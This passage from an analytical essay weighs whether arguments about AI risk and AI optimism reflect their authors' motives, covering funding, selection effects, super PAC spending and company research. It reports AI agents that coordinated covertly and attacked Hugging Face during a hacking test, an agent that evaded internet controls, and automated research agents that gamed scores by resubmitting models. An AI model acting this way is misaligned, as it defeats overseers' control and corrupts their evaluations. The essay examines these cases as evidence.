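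Later events can weaken an objection on the merits. Cegłowski said that trained AI systems couldn't be improved repeatedly except by retraining them on more data. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted that May. The figure is Anthropic's own and people still supervise the work, so Cegłowski could fairly say that this isn't runaway self-improvement. But it bears on what he and MIRI disagreed about, whereas no result from an AI laboratory could bear on whether the people who worry about AI resemble a congregation.

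MIRI also listed five propositions and said it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski's view if it stopped believing any of them. One is that a system can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. Another is that self-improvement could compound, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. A list like this lets critics check later whether an author is open to evidence, although MIRI would first have to specify what is supposed to double.

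In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom said that one objective of his book was to draw attention to the idea that success in AI could bring an existential risk. A critic could quote this against him, since it shows that he held the view before he wrote the book and wanted readers to take it seriously. But the same is true of anyone who writes a book to warn people about something. Bostrom also wanted to make enough progress on the problem for other people to see which research to do next, which is an odd aim for someone interested only in winning an argument.

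### The TESCREAL bundle

While O'Neil sorted futurists by background, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres sort them by intellectual ancestry. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human life and abilities, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind much of the effort to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, have roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability. According to Kris Yotam's wiki, they also claim that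 the movement's proponents can use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects.

Critics have mostly attacked the grouping. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and objects that Torres treats people who accept one of these ideas as if they accepted all of them. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. *Against TESCREALISM* argues more generally that one can discredit anything by inventing a category that groups it with bad things. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, in an essay linked from Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), consider the label a conspiracy theory. They are left-wing futurists who think that some of these philosophies have real flaws, so they aren't simply defending their friends.

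The charge of conspiracy theory seems too strong. Yudkowsky and Bostrom would each fit several of the seven labels, and noticing that people belong to overlapping groups isn't a conspiracy theory. If an AI company calls itself safe to avoid awkward questions about whom its products harm, that is worth exposing too.

But the paper is mainly about why people want to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, frames the question as how AGI became a dominant goal and what motivates the drive to build it. Someone could accept everything the paper says about eugenics and still think R1 to R4 are true. Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to work on well-defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols, rather than attempt an all-purpose system. Many people who accept the risk specimen would welcome developers taking that advice.

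### Does danger sell?

The commercial charge deserves more attention, because companies have paid people to make false claims before. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was using fear-mongering as a strategy of *regulatory capture*, or getting rules written to suit oneself. He was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that the progress of AI frightened him. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted businesses with annual revenue below $500 million. If so, the law was unlikely to crush startups, though it might still have suited Anthropic better than its larger competitors.

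Warnings about a product's danger can also advertise it, because a product that could bring down a power grid must be capable. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI said its model GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety framework. It began to release the model two days later, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most dangerous abilities, so the sequence doesn't prove cynicism, but the warning could still have helped market the model.

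Amodei then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). Zuckerberg implied the industry didn't need to slow down, although ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) shows that his company had held back a model. President Trump rejected the idea of guardrails.

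A suspicious reader will notice that an agreed slowdown suits whoever is already ahead, and that Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay appeared. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company had already dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Anthropic's defence, stopping alone might only give the lead to a less careful company, and Amodei had asked everyone to slow down together, but a company that cared only about winning would give the same explanation.

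Statements are easy to make, so what the companies gave up is more informative. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent evaded controls on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped its external hacking evaluations and suspended its riskier training for several weeks.

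Withholding a finished model costs these companies money and gives rivals time to catch up. If the companies had only wanted to look dangerous, they could have issued a press release and kept selling. The pauses are therefore decent evidence that executives believed something was wrong with their systems.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that the executives expect a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, and a senator had opened an investigation. Any business in that position has ordinary reasons to stop and check its product, as a carmaker does when the brakes fail. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the pauses cost, and investors had apparently not given up on the company. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (*OpenAI targets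 $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

Knowing that the executives were sincere would settle less than people think. Suppose that sincere executives would warn of catastrophe with probability 80% if RC were true and 40% if it were false, while insincere ones would warn in both cases. A reader starts at 50% confidence in RC and, before hearing any warning, gives even odds that the executives are sincere. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3, and her confidence rises to 56%. Now suppose she had already concluded from the pauses that the executives were 75% likely to be sincere. The ratio becomes 85 ÷ 55, or about 1.5, and her confidence rises to 61%. If she were certain of their sincerity, her confidence would rise to 67%, only about eleven points higher than at even odds. She could probably learn more from a single good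 experiment than from resolving her doubts about the companies' motives.

The commercial charge also applies only to people with something to sell, and many people who make AI risk arguments work for universities or charities. Companies have reasons to play down the danger as well, since some of them spend money to oppose regulation.

### Who stays and who writes

Even if every author were sincere and unpaid, the essays that reach a reader could give her a badly distorted picture, because people who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to write about it, while people who reject that view have hardly any.

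One sceptic about AI risk has compared this with door-to-door preaching. A man who has never thought about religion opens his door to two polite Christians with brochures and a ready answer to each of his doubts. He decides to wait until he has heard from the atheists too. None come, so he looks online and finds a forum full of rude jokes. He concludes that the Christians probably have the better case. But an atheist who thinks little depends on the question has no reason to go door to door, and those who do bother to argue are often the angry ones. The man has learned what belief and disbelief motivate people to do, but very little about whether God exists.

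Someone who looks into AI risk can have a similar experience. She finds careful articles, professional videos and full-time researchers arguing that the risk is serious, and some short dismissals and a lot of mockery from the other side. People who read the arguments and weren't convinced have mostly gone back to their jobs instead of writing rebuttals.

The effect can be very large. In this illustration, 10,000 capable people consider the arguments, and 30% of those who are convinced write an essay, compared with 1% of those who aren't.

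| Share of people convinced | Essays by convinced people | Essays by unconvinced people | Share of essays that are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 98 | 38% |
| 10% | 300 | 90 | 77% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 50 | 97% |

In the middle row, nine people out of ten found the arguments unconvincing, but more than three quarters of the essays say that AI is dangerous. The worried side also writes more essays, so its best one will probably be more persuasive. A reader could work out the share of people who were convinced if they knew how often convinced and unconvinced people write essays, but nobody knows those rates.

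A side isn't right just because it argues less. Scientists who thought certain refrigerants were destroying the ozone layer were more motivated to argue than people who thought it didn't matter, and the scientists were correct. Other motives can also make the side that denies a danger just as eager to argue. Fossil fuel companies had billions of dollars at stake and paid people to deny climate change.

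Selection also explains only some of the facts. It accounts for the number and polish of worried essays, but it doesn't explain why these people settled on AI rather than asteroids. It only partly explains the worry among researchers who build AI for a living, since they entered the field for other reasons. In the early years, people who wrote about the danger often got little money and some ridicule for it, so they weren't drawn in by an easy career.

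One remedy is to ask people who didn't select themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited skilled forecasters regardless of their opinions about AI, and paid them to study the risk and discuss it with people who were worried about it. The forecasters put the risk much lower than the worried people did. Recruiting this way removes one bias, but the forecasters can still be wrong. The institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

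### Forecasts and funding

The need for funding can also favor some forecasts over others. A *timeline* is a prediction of when AI will reach some level of ability. Short timelines help people raise funds, because few donors or governments will pay for something that might matter in two hundred years. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted a working simulation of the human brain within ten years. The European Union later funded his Human Brain Project heavily, but nobody had built the simulation by 2019.

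Fear of a rival can attract funding just as well. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers, and alarmed Americans started programmes of their own. By 1992 the Japanese project was ending in disappointment, and some American computer scientists told the New York Times privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to get more money from their own government.

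A sceptic who called short AI timelines a scam in 2019 relied on examples like these, and on an organisation that said AGI was probably less than 20 years away but kept many of its reasons secret. The organisation said it feared that publishing them would help someone build AGI sooner. That could be true, but an organisation with no reasons could say the same thing, so outsiders have only its word. The sceptic didn't think most people were consciously lying, and blamed self-deception and the way AI researchers treated critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, recalled that after he attacked the field's methods in 1965, his colleagues in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology "dared not be seen having lunch with me."

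These pressures are real, and anyone who reads a forecast in a funding appeal should remember them. But one reply to the sceptic was that many people with short timelines worked for nonprofits, and that AI progress won't necessarily be slow just because businesses are too optimistic about its speed. Progress since 2019 has also been fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take humans. By its estimates, this length grew from under four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for a model it tested in 2026. Nobody yet knows whether AGI will arrive by 2039, but someone who dismissed short timelines in 2019 because of who benefited from them would have been poorly prepared for this progress.

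*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* brings a related charge against *AI 2027*, a scenario about how AI might develop, backed by mathematical models. The post compares the models to the forecasts that politicians in its author's city produce for a new railway. Supporters assume that many drivers will switch to the train, opponents assume that few will, and someone skilled with a spreadsheet can justify any decision. People call this policy-based evidence making. The post says that the models contain many hidden assumptions, which rest on intuition and probably lean one way, but it doesn't accuse the scenario's writers of malice.

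Commenters on *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* said it cited only two blog posts against the models and described no particular fault in them. One added that METR's measurements are evidence, even if they are weak or cover too narrow a range of tasks. The author answered that a study of one thing isn't evidence for another, and that AGI is an extraordinary claim.

The railway comparison suggests a test. If someone adjusted a model to reach a chosen date, the model should keep giving that date, or one equally alarming, when new data arrive. The scenario's forecasters publish revisions, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead did in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so a critic can check whether the dates move in both directions. Even a rigged timeline would not affect the risk specimen, because none of R1 to R4 is about when anything will happen.

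### Warnings older than the industry

People were already making these arguments in the 1950s, which suggests that neither Silicon Valley nor AI safety funding produced them. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, came close to R2 in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He warned that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want.

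In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

None of these men had an AI company to promote. Good wasn't trying to frighten anyone, since his paper opens by saying that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine soon. Their work refutes the claim that startup culture produced the idea, but it doesn't show why people hold the idea now. It also doesn't show that the idea is correct, because they had no capable AI systems to observe and little else to reason from. Their views weren't independent either, since Good had worked with Turing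 during the war. Turing also mentioned *Erewhon*, a Victorian novel about machines that evolve, so fiction was part of the idea's history from the start.

As a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, which is evidence against the view that he began with a fear and looked for reasons to support it. In *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), he wrote that our only responsibility was to produce something smarter than ourselves. In 2000 he co-founded an institute, now called MIRI, to speed this up. He only later came to think that such a system might not share human values. He has described his earlier reasoning as a serious mistake in several essays, including *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008).

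So at least once, he gave up a conclusion that mattered a great deal to him. A critic can reply that he kept the more exciting half of it, since he still believed that superintelligence would transform everything and that his own work on it was unusually important. He changed only his view of whether the result would be good. The episode also can't show that he would change his mind again now, after more than twenty years of warning people.

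Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Bengio wrote that year that he had cut his estimate from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. He also described how hard it is for a researcher to accept that his life's work might do great harm.

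Both men had reasons to prefer the opposite conclusion, and they moved after seeing what new systems could do, so their worry is hard to explain as loyalty to a movement or as a sales pitch. But they mainly changed their view of how soon powerful AI would arrive. MIRI had already included Hinton in a 2017 list of respected scientists, meant to show that the concern didn't look like the work of cranks. Knowing how to build neural networks also doesn't make someone an expert on whether societies can control them, and Yann LeCun, who shared the same prize, disagrees with both men. The conversions we hear about are also a selected sample, because newspapers report it when a famous scientist becomes worried, whereas a junior researcher who stops worrying may just take another job.

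### An incident that bears on R2

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI gave an account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and METR published an independent investigation in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored.

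This is evidence for R2, the premise that people can't reliably specify or verify the goals of AI systems. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack an outside company, but its instructions and controls failed to prevent it. It didn't conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. An event like this is more likely if R2 is true than if it is false, even if whoever first proposed R2 did so to sell books. The attack is also hard to dismiss as advertising, because the victim reported it first.

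But it doesn't prove R2. One company may have been careless with methods that would have worked if used more carefully. The agents may also have had roughly the goal OpenAI intended, which was to do well in a hacking test, and pursued it in ways nobody had thought to forbid. Whether that counts as an unintended goal depends on how strictly one reads the premise.

The incident gives the other premises less support. The agents' persistence fits R1, but few people on either side doubted that developers would build systems that pursue goals. R3 is about resisting correction, which is different from breaking out of a test, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them. An optimist can also cite the incident in support of O2, because a dangerous fault appeared while the harm was still limited, though the further escape in September suggests that such faults are harder to repair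 than to notice. The incident provides almost no evidence about R4, because it doesn't show what would happen if far more capable systems did the same thing and nobody could stop them.

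## Were the arguments for AI optimism built to defend a prior conclusion?

An optimist can describe the attack on Hugging Face as a dangerous fault that appeared while it could still do only limited harm. A critic may reply that the optimist sees it this way because he has money in AI companies, can't bear the alternative, or is paid to say so. Each charge is probably true of somebody. As with the other side, how much it weakens an argument for AI optimism depends on whether the person would have made an equally convincing case if the conclusion had been false.

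### Money in AI companies

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has an obvious financial interest in AI. His firm was investing in AI start-ups when he published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), as Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* (2023) pointed out. Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (2023) reports that he told a podcast he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. So he had his conclusion before he began writing and wanted to change people's minds, but the same is true of most essayists.

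Andreessen spends much of the essay on his opponents' motives. He borrows economists' distinction between "Baptists" and "bootleggers" in reform movements, and illustrates it with the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while the bootleggers got rich by selling it illegally. In the AI debate, he says, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from new competitors. He adds that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

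He then concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and turns to their arguments. In response to the fear that AI will kill everyone, he argues that AI is mathematics and code, which people own and control. He says it doesn't want anything, because it isn't alive and didn't evolve to fight for survival. He also asks what evidence would show that the fear was mistaken. But he soon returns to motives. He suggests that some worried people want credit for the importance of their work, that others are "paid to be doomers", and that California has always had a lot of cults.

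Critics used the same method on Andreessen. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, said sarcastically that he "clearly has no ulterior motives". Alan Jacobs posted an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay and followed one of the links cited for the claim that universities and think tanks pay people to attack AI. Jacobs reported that it led to researchers who already worked at Stanford and had found many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern.

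If taking money from one side makes someone a bootlegger, then Andreessen is one too, since he is an investor who would profit from light regulation. But a reader can judge his arguments without knowing what he owns. To refute R1 and R3, he would have to explain why only living things can have goals in the sense those premises need. A heat-seeking missile isn't alive, yet it changes course to follow an aeroplane, and OpenAI's agents weren't alive when hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. His demand for a testable hypothesis is fairer. Researchers can test whether AI systems resist correction, and the results could count against R3.

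It is also hard to tell whether investors became optimistic about AI because they had money in it or invested because they were already optimistic. Suppose half of all people are optimistic about AI, and optimists are three times as likely as pessimists to buy shares in it. Three quarters of the shareholders will then be optimists, even if owning shares has never changed anyone's mind.

An investor has less reason to examine the danger of AI carefully than its size would suggest. He would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but selling his shares would do almost nothing to prevent one, and he would lose the profit if it never came.

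### Optimists with less to gain

The financial charge is much harder to make against Quintin Pope, who was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when the university's *The conscience of AI* profiled him in 2024. He became interested in AI around 2019 because he feared that things would "end up quite poorly for us". His early research studied how tiny changes to a film review could reverse an AI system's judgement of whether the review was positive. He became less worried while doing this work, and by 2024 he put the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1%.

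Pope won $50,000 in 2023 for an optimistic essay, but the prize came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also paid for a lot of research on AI risk, so it would be odd to call it a payment for reassurance. The essay is about the *sharp left turn*, a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable and its behaviour departs from human values. People often support this scenario by comparing it to human evolution, in which our ancestors went fairly quickly from being naked apes to travelling in space. Pope replies that this happened for specific reasons, and that the comparison supports a conclusion about AI only if the same reasons apply to it.

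If he is right, people who reject O1 lose one of their reasons for doing so. O1 could still be false, because a sudden jump could happen for a reason unrelated to evolution.

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast and became alarmed, and Pope's history is roughly the reverse. Both men gave up an earlier view, which is some evidence that each was open to reasons at the time, but their changes of mind don't show which man ended up closer to the truth. Pope's university doesn't explain why his work on film reviews reassured him. Someone else might have found it alarming that such small changes could fool the system.

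In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They pointed out that developers can inspect and alter every number inside an AI system, and control what it learns from and what it is rewarded for. Nobody has these advantages over another person. This argument directly challenges R2, and it relies on facts about how developers train AI, so a reader can assess it without trusting either author.

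Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose, welcomed their essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He said it had many interesting arguments, unlike the "ad hominem vibes-based drivel" he saw growing on both sides. Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having all the numbers inside a system is very different from understanding what they do, and that research into understanding them is slow. One of the essay's authors replied that Soares had completely misunderstood, because the point had almost nothing to do with that research.

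Soares admitted that he had only skimmed the essay, and its author admitted the same about Soares's reply. One reason people answer hastily is that they think an argument is wrong and have other things to do, but people on each side sometimes take a clever opponent's hasty objection as a sign that he doesn't want to face the argument.

Even if Pope and Belrose reached their view by looking at evidence, they may find it harder to give up now. They published the essay on a new website called AI Optimists and promised to answer the main pessimistic arguments in a later document. Belrose also said she had a good "error theory", an explanation of why many people were too pessimistic. The debaters who came to believe their assigned side after fifteen minutes had much less invested in it than people who have named a website after their view or, on the worried side, founded an institute.

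### Can people bear to believe it?

Nearly everyone would prefer that AI didn't kill us all, so wishful thinking could affect even people with no financial or professional stake in AI. It may be especially strong among people who build AI. Bengio has admitted that a researcher finds it hard to accept that his life's work might do great harm, which is useful evidence because he was describing his own reluctance.

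But it is hard to show that a particular optimist is in denial, because almost anything he does can be read as a sign of it, whether he ignores the argument for AI risk or writes a long rebuttal. Fear can distort people's judgement too. Andreessen regards worry about AI as the latest in a long series of panics about new technology, though he allows that a moral panic can start from a legitimate concern.

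Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, led to an argument about whether writers should bring up denial. They say that a future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfil "strange alien purposes", so an AI with such purposes wouldn't happen to create that future, just as we wouldn't happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. They say they could end the chapter there, but that in their experience "this bitter pill is often hard for people to swallow".

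In *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?*, LessWrong user enfascination (September 2025) objected to this passage, arguing that people who want to find the truth together have to assume that the other person wants it too. A writer who treats disagreement as emotional avoidance has stopped making that assumption. In enfascination's view, it would have been more honest for Yudkowsky and Soares to present the premise as an assumption and let readers judge the book on that basis.

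Cole Wyeth replied that no rule forbids writers from mentioning that readers may be biased. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were being unusually honest in saying that they expected motivated disagreement, and noted that they then gave more detailed arguments. He also thought the remark mostly served to mark the end of the main argument and the start of the answers to common objections. enfascination answered that Yudkowsky and Soares expected *only* motivated disagreement and gave no sign that they might be subject to the same bias. Wyeth then asked which strong argument they had failed to address, and enfascination left that for another thread.

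According to Wyeth, the book goes on to argue the point, so the passage isn't Bulverism. But enfascination is right that writers who attribute disagreement to denial may stop learning from it. Suppose half of readers would reject a sound argument for such a horrible conclusion, mostly out of denial, and three quarters would reject an unsound one. A rejection is then 1.5 times as likely if the argument is unsound. Someone who started at even odds and heard one reader reject the argument should be 60% confident that it is unsound, even though denial is common.

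A third commenter, Archimedes, addressed the disputed premise more directly. Human flourishing is, almost by definition, not the *most efficient* way to serve an alien purpose, so the question is whether some alien purposes could be compatible with it anyway. On Archimedes's reading, the book doesn't rule this out, but claims that human flourishing is a small target that we are very unlikely to hit without far better understanding and control of AI. Readers can consider that claim without deciding who is in denial.

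### Paying for the message

Critics don't have to guess at the motives behind a paid message. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). According to Fortune (2025), it had $100 million behind it, and its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It supports candidates from both parties who favour light regulation of AI.

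Other groups have joined in, including one on the other side. The table draws on reports by Transformer (*How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*) and Futurism.

| Group | Known sources of money | Amount reported | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, Brockman and his wife, the AI company Perplexity | Over $125 million raised | Fewer state laws on AI |
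| Build American AI | $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, other donors undisclosed | At least $500,000 spent on adverts to recruit supporters | National rules in place of state ones |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | $65 million planned | State politicians who oppose AI regulation |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, its only disclosed donor | $75 million sought | Politicians who would let states regulate AI |

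Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026, after giving $20 million to two affiliated committees (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

Build American AI provides the clearest example of a commissioned argument. It began as an offshoot of Leading the Future that would advertise the industry's preferred laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). In April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI, and Build American AI provided sample scripts. *The Influence Machine*, which draws on reporting in WIRED, says the agency wanted influencers with left-leaning audiences, and that viewers would not learn who had paid.

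A script is about as close as possible to a contract that fixes the conclusion. The influencer will read it whether or not it is true, so her reading it is no evidence that it is. A million dollars buys 200 videos at $5,000 each, and a viewer who sees several may think that several people reached the same opinion independently.

The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, blamed OpenAI and Palantir by name in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). Both companies denied giving money to either organisation, according to FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed*. Leading the Future's publicly known links to the two companies are through individuals, Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. That distinction may not reassure many people, but a critic who accuses a company of paying should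 have evidence that it paid.

Build American AI also said it had more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts asking people for their contact details, or slightly more than a dollar per name. Some adverts said that "Congress must act now", so a few supporters may have thought they were asking for stricter rules. Transformer also criticised Public First Action, which describes itself as fighting "Big Tech" although its one known donor was worth $380 billion.

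All this is good evidence that people with money in AI are trying to influence policy, but weak evidence about AI optimism arguments, because so little of the money pays for one. For example, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that before a Republican primary in Texas, an affiliate of Leading the Future spent about $372,000 on an advert that called a candidate a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. The influencers' scripts were about China taking American jobs. Neither the advert nor the scripts support any of O1 to O4, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone could agree with both. The main danger to readers is probably that, as the persuasion experiments suggested, the side that can afford to say more has an advantage whether or not it is right.

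### A company tests its own optimism

Company-funded research gives readers more to check than slogans do. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI systems. Chen did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, where Kirchner works. Anthropic benefits if people believe that safety research can keep up with its products, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. An optimist could cite the result for O4 and against R2.

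The ten *alignment failures*, or ways in which a system behaves contrary to what people intend, included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each failure, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them out on a small, publicly available model. They could spend about 30 minutes training it each time and keep going for up to 48 hours. Public tests measured the failure before and after training, and the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

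share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of its gap. The researchers combined three to five tests for each failure so that a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement.

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's own summary. These figures are somewhat too high, because the researchers reported the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure. If 150 methods were all equally good and each measurement was typically off by 3 points, the highest score would overstate the true one by about 8 points.

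Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. For each failure, they also used a test that the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on that test for all ten failures. If the methods did nothing and each result were a coin flip, this would happen about once in 1,024 tries. So the improvements are very probably real, even if the figures overstate their size.

Anthropic wrote in its summary that the agents' methods worked "without degrading capabilities", but in the paper Chen and colleagues claim only that the methods "largely" preserve general ability. They report in an appendix that the models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, and that in five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop is small enough to be chance, and the researchers' check was designed to reject a method only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points.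 But ten drops out of ten are much harder to attribute to chance, just as ten improvements are, although some of the cases used the same model and so aren't fully independent.

The comparison with people also needs care. Anthropic's summary says that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The first figure comes from the agents' best methods after many attempts, while the second is the average for six researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing how it did. Further down, the summary gives a much less dramatic comparison, in which the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal. An advocate would naturally lead with the first comparison, though both may be accurate and the summary also warns that this isn't a direct contest.

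A reader who wants to know how far Anthropic's interest matters can separate the claims by what it would take to check them.

| Claim | What an outsider can do | What she must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The methods reduce the ten failures in small models | Run the published code on the same public models and tests | That nobody left out unsuccessful runs |
| General ability hardly suffers | Read the scores in the appendix, or measure other abilities | Very little |
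| The models also behave better in open-ended conversations | Repeat the conversations with a different judge | That Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran and graded them, judged fairly |
| Only 39 of 1,601 attempts involved cheating | Read the examples in the paper | That Claude Opus 4.8 caught most of its own cheating |
| A weaker Claude model nearly matched Anthropic's own safety training | Almost nothing, because the model is private | The whole result |

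A false claim about public models would be risky for Anthropic even if most readers never rerun the experiments, since any competitor or graduate student with the right hardware could expose it. That risk doesn't apply to the last row. In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 examples. Anthropic says this was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, which would imply that the normal procedure uses some 36 million examples, but it hasn't published that procedure. People can check the paper's own comparison, which is with two published procedures that used about 300,000 and 1.4 million examples.

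In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An advocate who keeps trying his argument on new audiences does much the same thing. If the monitor missed half of the cheating, the true rate would be about 5% instead of 2.4%.

Some of the evidence favours the researchers. Their paper seems to have become more cautious as they revised it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which looks like an earlier version, has a bolder title and says that an "objective benchmark" decides whether a fix works. The later paper refers more modestly to evaluations chosen in advance. The researchers also report the loss in instruction-following that Anthropic's summary leaves out.

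Anthropic made a more damaging admission in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, where it said that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as it later found. An advocate would rather not say this, because a company's reassurances depend on such audits. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely, was moderately encouraged by how much it disclosed in its separate August 2026 risk report. But in *Anthropic Risk Report* he said his view depended on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders can't verify.

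The admission also limits what the experiment can show, even if everyone was honest. The agents had tests to aim at and worked on failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research is hard for people to judge, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious mistakes that nobody notices, even if the AI wasn't trying to sabotage anything. Chen and colleagues cite the same argument as a limit on their results, and add that they didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

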